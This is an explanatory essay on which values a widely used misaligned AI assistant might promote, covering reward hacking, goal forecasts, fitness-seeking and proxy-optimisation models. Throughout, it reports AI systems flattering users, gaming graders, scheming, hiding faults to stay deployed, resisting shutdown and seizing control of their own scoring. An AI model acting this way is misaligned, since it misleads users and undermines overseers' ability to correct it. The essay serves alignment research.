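# Which values a widely deployed misaligned AI system would promote

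## The question and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or dispositions differ from what its developers, its users or people in general would endorse. Much of the field works on preventing misalignment. A separate question is what would happen if a great many people used a misaligned system and hardly anyone checked its work. This includes which goals the system would have, whether its use would spread them, and whether people would be worse off.

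Suppose one company runs a single assistant that several hundred million people use for advice, letters and errands. The company trained it partly on users' approval, which made it more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Staff read a tiny sample of what it does. Nobody intended to build a flatterer, but the answer that pleases users isn't always the one that helps them, and the ratings measure only whether users were pleased.

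The scale in that example is now modest. OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) uses a looser measure, which counts anyone who opens the app once a month. OpenAI also claims to handle one search-like query for every five that Google handles, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained the comparison.

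These products also include agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's agents, called "dots", run all the time and act without a prompt. The user confirms every payment, as Mediasat reports, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes a view in which users can follow tasks and stop them. But a user who confirms a payment checks the price and the shop, and probably doesn't check why the agent chose that shop. If each of 1.2 billion users asked one question a week, and a reviewer could read 500 answers a day for five days a week, the company would need 480,000 reviewers to read every answer.

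### Three links

The worry about such a system is that its goals differ from ours, that wide use serves or spreads those goals, and that the result is bad for people. Any one of these three claims can be false while the others are true. Developers might train a model out of flattering its users, leaving no differing goal to spread. A model might favour odd outcomes whenever someone asks it an open question, but be used only to reformat spreadsheets, where that preference has no effect. An assistant might nudge a billion people toward metric units and shorter sentences, against its makers' wishes, without leaving anyone much worse off.

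Someone who gives each of the three claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together a one in eight chance. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a longer argument of this kind, with six premises that each assume the earlier ones. That argument is narrower because it concerns systems that seek power over people, while an assistant that flatters its users could do harm without seeking power.

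Researchers define misalignment by different standards. Carlsmith uses the designers' intentions, and counts behaviour as misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a stock is incompetent, not misaligned. An employee who steals from the company is a closer analogy for misalignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) instead uses widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, such as a preference for honesty. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. Carlsmith grants that a paperclip-maximising machine is fully aligned with a designer who wanted only paperclips, though few other people would share that wish. A definition that mentions developers, users and people in general covers both views, but anyone using it has to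 specify each time whose endorsement is missing. Misalignment is also a matter of degree.

Here, an AI system's *values* are the outcomes and principles that its choices consistently favour. Having values in this sense does not require the system to feel or believe anything. It also requires less than having a "goal" as Ngo and colleagues define it, which means consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. They leave open how far existing networks do this. A model that leans toward agreement in every conversation values agreement in our sense, even if nothing inside it plans for agreement. To *promote* a value is to make it more prevalent or better served in the world, whether by acting on it, persuading people or shaping other AI systems.

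A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for what someone really wants. The assistant's proxy is approval, which stands in for *human flourishing*, something much harder to measure. Human flourishing means people's lives going well by standards they would endorse on reflection, and it includes their health, relationships, knowledge and control over their own lives. What people approve of can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, remarks in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) that flattering and deceiving people is a reasonable way for a system to get a high reward, even though the same people would have given it a lower reward had they been more careful.

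### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and its dispositions come from the procedures that adjust them. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The resulting model can continue a sermon, a forum quarrel or a physics paper, and express the attitudes typical of each. Developers then narrow this range in several ways. They train the model on example conversations that show the behaviour they want, and some also have a model revise or grade answers according to written principles. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, usually through a second model that predicts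 those ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

No one ever writes a goal directly into the network. A capable model may represent its developers' intentions quite accurately, but Ngo and colleagues point out that this does not make it adopt them as its own goals. The training algorithm keeps whatever lowers the training error, with some bias toward simple solutions, and a desirable goal has no special advantage.

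*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the training target in ways its designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the raters. Language models have hacked rewards in more elaborate ways. OpenAI's o1 model hacked its own virtual environment to reach hidden information it needed for a task. In another study, further RLHF made models better at convincing human raters that false answers were correct.

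Reward hacking is a behaviour, and it may or may not leave the system with a lasting goal. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is sound. In the same paper's toy environment, the system was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key, and during training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers then supplied more keys than boxes, the system still competently collected keys, though most of them had no box to open.

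### Intelligence and goals

We can't count on a highly intelligent system to see that its goal is a bad proxy and adopt better aims. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a reason in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent system could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

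The natural objection is that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them is motivated by them. Bostrom replies that, even if this is true, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom's reply depends partly on how "intelligence" is defined. A critic could define it to include moral insight, but would still have to address the possibility of a machine that plans brilliantly without that insight.

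Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, not about what is likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. A later defence, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, goes somewhat further, claiming that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad spectrum of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could directly or indirectly build. But the possibility of building an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand tells us little about which goals an AI will have when a company trains it on human writing and human ratings. Bostrom guessed that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He wrote before today's language models existed, and his guess looks less reliable for a system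 that starts from human text.

One can guess at some of what an AI system would pursue along the way without knowing its final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where a "drive" is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own scoring. More time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess. Omohundro therefore predicts that the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers take great care.

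Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and restated their idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Influence also belongs on the list, and Ngo and colleagues include getting other agents to cooperate through manipulation or coalitions.

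The argument applies only if the system plans and its goal reaches far enough into the future. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and observe that this gives a coffee-fetching machine a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives. Bostrom concedes that accumulation may not be worthwhile for an agent that has rivals of similar power or lacks easy ways to turn raw resources into something useful. He also disliked the word "drive", because people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without any urge to file them. Whether seeking survival and resources would end in catastrophe depends on much more than the thesis. More users, more trust and fewer restrictions would probably serve the assistant's long-range goals, whatever they are, if it has any.

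### Many copies, few corrections

Human advisers' biases partly cancel across a population because they differ from person to person, but the biases of a widely deployed model are the same in every copy. If *n* advisers have independent biases that scatter around zero with a typical size σ, their average bias has a typical size of σ/√*n*, which for ten thousand advisers is a hundredth of σ. The average bias of ten thousand copies of one model is as large as that of a single copy. In practice the contrast is smaller, because human advisers also share some biases from reading the same textbooks and copying one another.

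People use oversight to find a shared bias and train it out. Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades, while few people understand any of these domains. People would no longer be able to judge the systems' decisions, so they would increasingly train the systems on outcomes, and other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. He does not think this is bad in itself, and his optimistic futures also include it, with good AI keeping bad AI in check. But correcting a shared bias would then depend on AI systems that may have the same bias.

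When people check only some of a system's behaviour and give a low reward to the bad behaviour they catch, training can push the system toward behaving well or toward hiding bad behaviour better. Christiano says it is unclear which will happen. He also expects that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly in advance.

### Whose values

A system can also do great harm while doing what someone wants it to do. A government that uses an obedient model to identify dissidents is promoting its own values, and the model only makes the work faster. Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) sets out the usual labels: misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and accident if nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error.

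Grace doubts that realistic cases can be sorted into misalignment, misuse and accident. In her example, Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy, and his firm will struggle without it and thrive with it. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses. This looks like misalignment because the strange values that win out are the systems' own. It also looks like misuse because Bob chose the outcome knowingly, and for the legislators who left the choice to him it may have been an accident. The result needed both Bob's indifference and the systems' goals. In similar cases, Carlsmith counts bad behaviour as "unintended" even if a designer foresaw it and deployed the system anyway, and he admits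 that this classification is not particularly principled.

A rough test that separates the clearer cases is whether the system's behaviour would follow if the people in charge changed their minds. The obedient surveillance model would stop, but Bob's strategist would not once it controlled everything. The flattering assistant falls somewhere between them. Suppose its makers discover the flattery, notice that it keeps subscribers, and leave it in. Training produced the disposition without anyone planning it, but it now persists because the company prefers the revenue. Each flattering answer then serves both the model's values and the company's.

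## Forecasts of the goals that training would produce

The way a company trains a neural network makes some goals more likely than others. *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sorts the possibilities into six hypotheses. Kokotajlo published it alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several colleagues about the next few years of AI development.

The forecast is about Agent-3, a fictional system from that scenario. Its makers train it by reinforcement learning on video games, mathematics, coding and computer work. Programs check the answers to some tasks and other AI systems judge the rest, so people do almost none of the grading. A document called the "Spec" describes how Agent-3 should behave, but about 95% of the research effort goes into making it better at its tasks. Agent-3 understands human concepts and intentions at least as well as people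 do, so misunderstanding would not explain any wrong goals it ended up with. The company that made it uses 200,000 copies as research engineers. A public assistant would have a different job, but a company could train one in much the same way, and the same six hypotheses would apply.

### Goals taken from the developers

The simplest hypothesis is that the system adopts the written specification, the text developers use to translate what they want into rewards, such as instructions to human raters or a list of principles for an AI grader. Training for honesty as the document defines it might produce an honest system. But graders make mistakes, and whenever appearing to obey the document scores better than obeying it, training pushes the network toward appearing to obey. A widely used assistant that adopted the specification would promote the values in it and reproduce its omissions. If the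 document required the assistant to protect its users' privacy but omitted the people those users talk about, the same gap would appear in hundreds of millions of conversations.

The system might instead follow the developers' intentions, even where the document's wording differs. Kokotajlo compares the document to a legal code. Legal codes are very long and many people have worked on them, yet judges still disagree in good faith about new cases. A system that understands people well could fill the gaps as the developers would have wished. But employees often know exactly what their boss intends and do something else. It is also unclear whose intentions would count when hundreds of people work on the project. And the document affects training more directly than the developers' intentions do, because the grader reads it when scoring an answer. A system that followed those intentions would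 promote its developers' aims, which would be good for other people only if they share those aims.

Kokotajlo gives the highest probability to a distorted version of the document or the intentions, in which the system adopts some principles but not others. Some principles are easier to check than others. A grader can usually tell whether the system finished a task, but not whether it was honest along the way. Some principles also lower the system's helpfulness score more than others. A rule against assisting unethical schemes lowers it every time the system refuses a job, while a rule against threatening to kill users never does.

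Training can also change how a system interprets a principle without changing the principle's wording. For example, the Spec might tell Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 might conclude that humanity would be better off if its own company slowed down. Thinking about this would take time away from its task, and staff who noticed would probably treat it as a bug and keep training. Training therefore favours the belief that the company's work is what humanity needs. Kokotajlo's main doubt about this hypothesis is whether a system that had drifted this far would still think in terms of the Spec.

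An assistant with distorted goals would promote recognisable human values without the demanding parts. It would be polite, hard-working and against violence, but its idea of honesty would let it mislead people a good deal by omission. The flattering assistant is another example, if it has learned to treat "helpful" as "pleasing".

### Goals taken from the scoring

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the system might come to value high scores themselves. Such a system might try to get reinforced, or it might try to do whatever the graders would have reinforced, even after training has stopped. These two goals would lead to different behavior if the system got a chance to edit the code that scores it.

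The argument for this hypothesis is that a system with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one that pursues only a high score, and training corrects it each time. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines training a system by marking its answers himself. The system could learn to answer honestly and accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer Karnofsky will think is correct. The two rules score the same except when he is wrong, when telling him what he already believes scores better. Over many questions, his marking therefore favours the rule he didn't want. Having a panel audit some of the answers is only a limited help, because the system can then learn to convince the panel.

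Kokotajlo lists several replies. Training has a finite number of steps, and real conflicts between the Spec and the score may be too rare to matter. Human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet few people apart from drug addicts and committed egoists care mainly about their own reinforcement. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that when parents punish stealing, a few children learn only not to get caught, but most acquire some real aversion to theft. A competent safety team could also test for score-seeking by offering the system reward for something the Spec plainly forbids.

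A widely used assistant whose goal was to get high scores would promote whatever looks good to a likely grader. In arithmetic, this is nearly the same as doing the work well, but when a user is wondering whether to leave a job, it may mean recommending what the user has already decided.

The system could also come to pursue a proxy, something that correlated with high scores during training. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze but always put the cheese near the top-right corner, and the network learned to head for the corner. In Kokotajlo's example, if Agent-3 learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games, it might like making score counters go up. If someone later added a shiny counter to its Slack workspace, the counter would distract it somewhat from its job.

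Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a system would seek resources as an instrumental goal, because they help it achieve something else. Kokotajlo suggests that training might make a system value resources, knowledge or novelty for their own sake, because they helped with so many tasks. People seem to have come to value reputation and career success in a similar way.

Honesty and helpfulness also go along with high scores, so the system could just as well have learned those. Which goal it learns depends on which concepts a network most easily learns as goals, and Kokotajlo says that predicting this is more an art than a science, if it is even that. An assistant that valued rising numbers would promote step counts, follower counts and test scores past the point where they help its users. One that valued information for its own sake would ask its users more questions than it needed to.

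### Goals from elsewhere

The remaining hypothesis is that a language model might take its goals from the large amount of fiction about AI in its training data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a small demonstration with Claude Opus 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, including words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example in stories of AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded an interest in them. The opening words already implied a secret goal, and the model only filled in what it was, so the result is better evidence that the model learned the story than that it has the goal of making paperclips.

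Other candidates in this group have little in common. A system might reason about ethics and arrive at some grand ideology, as people sometimes do. If there is an objective morality that all sufficiently intelligent minds discover and obey, the system might behave well. Or it might have almost any simple goal, since a system that plans far ahead has a reason to perform well in training regardless of its final goal.

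The argument for the catch-all hypothesis is that it covers the vast majority of possible goals. But for nearly any particular goal it covers, nobody has a convincing explanation of how training would produce it. It is also unclear whether tropes from training text would persist through long reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is not much use for planning, because an assistant of this type might promote a moral doctrine, a film villain's programme or something nobody has thought of.

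### Mixtures

One system can have several of these goals, and Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways of combining them. One is a *weighted compromise*, in which the system cares about all of its goals in every situation and trades them off against each other. For example, a person might give 10% of their income to charity and spend the rest on their family.

In an *if-else compromise*, the system pursues one goal when some condition holds and another goal otherwise. Kokotajlo imagines an Agent-3 that believes it follows the Spec but has convinced itself that getting high scores is usually the best way to do so. It more or less ignores the Spec in 95% of situations, but obeys in the other 5%, where the Spec explicitly forbids or requires something, even if that lowers its score.

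The difference would matter a great deal in wide use. An assistant that weighed honesty against flattery would be slightly too kind to everybody. An if-else assistant, which put honesty first in some situations and flattery first in others, might refuse to lie about the dose of a medicine but tell every user that their business plan is excellent. A tester who asked only about medicines would miss the flattery.

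### Three colleagues' estimates

Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely different kinds of goals were to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
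| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Each column adds up to far more than 100% because several rows can be true at once. The sum of the probabilities of several events is the expected number of them that will happen, whether or not the events are independent. Without the two rows on compromises, the probabilities for the six kinds of goal add up to 260%, 250% and 250%, so all three forecasters expect about two and a half of the six kinds to be prominent in the same system.

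The three forecasters agree on how mixed the goals would be, but much less on which goals would be included. Kokotajlo thinks reward is as likely as not to feature prominently, while Larsen puts the odds at 19 to 1 against. Larsen is nearly sure that something from the catch-all would feature, and the other two give it even odds. *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of the forecast, tentatively names a "champion" for some of the hypotheses, and the names fit the table fairly well. It lists Kokotajlo for the distorted version and Lifland for developers' intentions, each with a question mark.

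These three people wrote a scenario together and considered the same imaginary system and the same list of arguments. The gap between 50% and 5% probably comes from different hunches about what networks learn easily, and perhaps from different ideas of what counts as "prominent". It seems unlikely that one of them knew of a decisive experiment that the others had missed. They call themselves extremely uncertain. Averaging the three reward figures gives 25%, which none of them gave as an estimate, and a reader would have no good reason to trust it more than the separate guesses.

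Even so, the table implies an upper limit on the chance that either the specification or the developers' intentions would feature prominently in undistorted form. The chance that at least one of two things happens can't be more than the sum of their chances, so the limit is 40% on Kokotajlo's figures, 35% on Larsen's and 80% on Lifland's. The published table still had its original figures in April 2026, so it doesn't reflect anything the three learned from a further year of new models.

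### Fitness-seeking

In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find closely related goals plausible. Reward-seeking and these related goals are forms of *fitness-seeking*, which means wanting whatever gets a system's behaviour reinforced, selected or deployed. A fitness-seeker might want a high score for the whole task or strong reinforcement of the step it is taking now, or it might want to be the system that people end up using.

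The first two of these can look the same in training. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm reinforces the step at time *t* in proportion to its *return*:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose a task has two steps, each followed by a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The first step has a return of 1.9, and the second has a return of 1, because the reward already received doesn't count toward it. A system that cares only about the return on its current step therefore doesn't care about the first reward once it reaches the second step. But developers often give language models a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting (γ = 1), every step then has the same return as the whole task, and the system's ordinary behaviour doesn't show whether it wants the return on its current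 step or on the whole task.

Mallen explains why such goals would survive training by comparing fitness-seekers with *schemers*, systems that perform well in training only because this serves some long-term goal of their own. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "do well here, because that helps later, and stop if it ceases to help". This reasoning never changes what the schemer does during training, so it may fade or never form. A fitness-seeker doesn't need it, because its goal leads directly to the rewarded action on every kind of task, and so training reinforces that goal on all of them. But a patchwork of separate habits could score just as well, and Mallen thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

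Most fitness-seeking goals are short-term, because a system's success in training never depended on what happened years later. They are also selfish, even towards other copies of the same system. As Mallen explains in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), one copy would report another's misbehaviour if the report earned it a good score. These goals are often easy to satisfy as well. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that if a system wants a high score from a grader, the company can just give it one. The same Redwood Research post compares this to hunger, a product of evolution that is now fairly cheap to satisfy. The exception is a system that wants to be deployed. It would give up reward to stay in use and hide faults that might get it withdrawn, and if it wanted the most important work, the company would find it hard to satisfy.

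What a fitness-seeker promotes in deployment depends on what it expects people to check. Mallen compares the result to a Potemkin village because it would look good but have little substance. A fitness-seeking legal assistant would make sure that its citations exist, since a clerk might look them up, but it might leave a gap in the argument that only a specialist would notice. If hardly anyone checked its work, there would be more gaps. What the system would do if it became convinced that nobody was scoring it is less clear. It might act as if it were still in training, or its other motives, good or bad, might determine its behavior.

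This last possibility is one way modest goals could become ambitious. A system that wants reward and finds there is none has a reason to reconsider what it wants, and Mallen thinks the outcome of such reflection is hard to predict. A system could also become ambitious because it was given a very ambitious task, because one cover-up led to others, or by chance. This might only need to happen once. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of forming a grand long-term goal, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

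That copy would still have to win over the others, which it could do through shared memory files, messages, common code or further training. Mallen expects long-term goals to have an advantage in this, because a copy that wants to reshape the world benefits from recruiting others, while one that only wants a good score on its current task gains nothing from changing their goals. Score-seeking copies might even help without changing their own goals, if an ambitious copy could credibly promise them reward. However, goals have less room to drift if the company keeps training the system while people use it, because the system has to keep scoring well and always has a score to seek.

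Fitness-seekers could also become dangerous without their goals changing. A very capable system might find that seizing control of its own scoring is more reliable than trusting people to keep rewarding it. Mallen isn't sure that systems this capable would still be fitness-seekers, and he describes the whole analysis as speculative.

### Strange goals or human-like goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can usefully make such a list, because one can infer little from how a mind was trained about what it will want once it leaves the conditions of its training. As the economist Robin Hanson summarises their examples in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, nobody watching natural selection could easily have predicted that people would like ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception, or that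 peacocks would like enormous tails. On this view, the AI systems that descend from today's would want things that are just as odd and hard to foresee, so all six hypotheses except the catch-all would be too simple.

The main reply is that language models begin with human writing, so they have the concepts of honesty and kindness before anyone starts rewarding those traits. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them care about it as such. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The trained model's goals would then largely be those of a character from human text. As evidence, they mention that Claude talks about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar, which suggests that it is drawing on human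 characters.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers in the book's online supplement. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they compare the model to an actress and argue that learning to act like any one of us on request should not be expected to make a system much like a human. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they accept that human concepts may become mixed into a system's drives, but argue that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target and that most near misses still end badly for people.

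The actress comparison seems strongest against the claim that the whole network is human-like, which Marks and colleagues don't quite make. They are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything the system does, or whether the network behind it has some agency of its own. If the character accounts for nearly everything, the strangeness of the network matters less. If heavy reinforcement learning erodes the character, or the network pursues ends of its own, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger.

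The persona view makes the system's goals easier to imagine, but those human-like goals could still be bad. The characters in human writing include con artists, flatterers and murderous computers, and training that rewards flattery may select a flatterer.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes a middle position. He accepts that AI systems may have alien motivations but argues that they could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Small errors in a system's goals are most worrying when it optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, and Carlsmith says developers don't need to build systems like that. An assistant with strange motivations but no long-term goals might still serve its users well. He thinks this holds better for systems of intermediate ability than for vastly superhuman ones, which are the main subject of the book.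 The two sides may disagree less about assistants doing familiar tasks than their titles suggest.

### Ranking the possibilities

The three forecasters agree on part of the ranking. Each thinks a distorted version of the developers' wishes is more likely to feature in a system's goals than their actual specification or intentions. None rates reward as more likely than proxies. All three give at least an 80% chance to an if-else compromise, so they expect a system's goals to change with the situation. This suggests testing an assistant in ordinary, ambiguous cases as well as in blatant ones.

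The ordering doesn't make the percentages measurements. Nobody derived the 70% from a count of past systems, and no agreed test would establish that a goal "featured prominently". Arguments from training are also limited. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. For example, an honest assistant, a score-seeking one and a schemer could all give the same answer to an exam question. Telling them apart requires a situation where honesty, a high score and a long-term plan each call for a different answer. The post also concedes that its method of predicting motives leaves out the effects of a system's reflection.

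## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete objective

We could forecast a system's goals and still not know how much harm a slightly wrong goal would do. A system that pursued nearly everything people value might give them nearly everything they want, or it might leave them worse off than before. Several researchers have studied this with mathematical models that specify exactly what people want, what the system pursues and how strongly it optimises.

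The models develop an older idea called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Exam results are a fair guide to a school's teaching until funding depends on them and schools start drilling pupils for the exam. The law leaves open how bad this gets. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), that depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Suppose a company generates a million answers to a question and uses a model to pick the one with the highest predicted rating. The chosen answer will probably be superb if superb answers are more common than bad answers that the model mistakenly rates as superb, and will probably be one of those bad answers if they are more common. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme successes, optimising the measure goes from useful to useless, and then to harmful.

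### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who can't list everything that people value. A state of the world is a list of values for L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The designer gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

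By their Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits ends at its floor, s*ₖ = bₖ. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then increase, so the system could not have settled there. The system lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources that could increase the proxy.

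Their example is a simplified, hypothetical recommender system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the community's well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and limited attention and screen space mean that A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), raises A and B together, and can't push any attribute below 0.

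| Stage | A, B, C, D | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains all lost | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does a lot of good, because A and B are so low that raising them takes little from C and D. After (5, 5, 5, 5), each gain in the proxy lowers utility. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86. A company that tracked only the proxy would see improvement at every step.

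The loss in this illustration is modest and depends on the starting point. If the original ranking had given a utility of only 8, ending at 14.1 would be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply a bad result.

Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which utility can fall without limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states that are at least that good, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, must be compact. Here this means roughly that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the state remains possible and that good. If the condition holds, then for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that whenever bₖ < B, full optimisation brings utility down to u or lower. The theorem also shows that without the condition, this guarantee of harm fails for at least some proxies.

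Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. If utility and the resource limit were both plain sums, the system could keep trading content diversity for revenue one for one without changing total utility. But in most of life, continuing to give up one good thing for another eventually does more harm than good.

A second illustration, with the same utility and proxy, shows how far utility can fall. The limit is now e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D ≤ 4, and all four attributes start at 0, which is already the best possible state. Each further increase in an attribute uses more of the limit than the last, and each further cut frees less. If the floor is −10, the system pushes C and D down to −10, which lets it raise A and B to only about 0.69 each. Utility falls from 0 to about −18.6. With a floor of −100, utility falls to about −198.6, and this extra loss of 180 raises the proxy by less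 than 0.0001. The system would still make that trade, because the loss doesn't lower the proxy.

The harm therefore depends on how bad the omitted thing can get. An assistant whose objective left out typography could at worst produce ugly lettering, but one whose objective left out people's control over their own lives could do far more damage.

### Listing everything with the wrong weights

Making sure the objective leaves nothing out does not always solve the problem. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, and suggests that researchers also study proxies that include every attribute but are simpler than what people really want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this suggestion and proves that such proxies can also fail badly.

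Their result concerns the states where raising one attribute requires lowering another. If people place a low value, η, on any one of these states, then there is a proxy that increases with every attribute but, when fully optimised, leads to a state that people value at η or less. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rewards both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. Serving the most meals possible, with satisfaction at zero, is one of these states, so fully optimising some proxy that rewards both will lead to it.

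Undervaluing an attribute is much less dangerous than leaving it out, at least when attributes trade off as smoothly as in these examples, but the harm still depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives C and D half the weight of A and B. Full optimisation then ends near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of about 19 out of a possible 20. If C and D get a tenth of the weight, utility ends at about 15.5, slightly below where it started. In the illustration with exponentials, giving C and D half weight leads to a loss of about 0.24, and lowering the floor further doesn't change that. The loss is 18.6 when the proxy omits them.

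Cross and colleagues also studied proxies that match people's values in almost every state of the world. In a small example, a system controls two railway switches with four possible arrangements. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. With many switches, it could value millions of arrangements correctly and still steer toward the crash. They proved that if possible states form a continuous range, then for any error rate and tolerance above zero, some proxy matches people's values within those limits and is still catastrophic.

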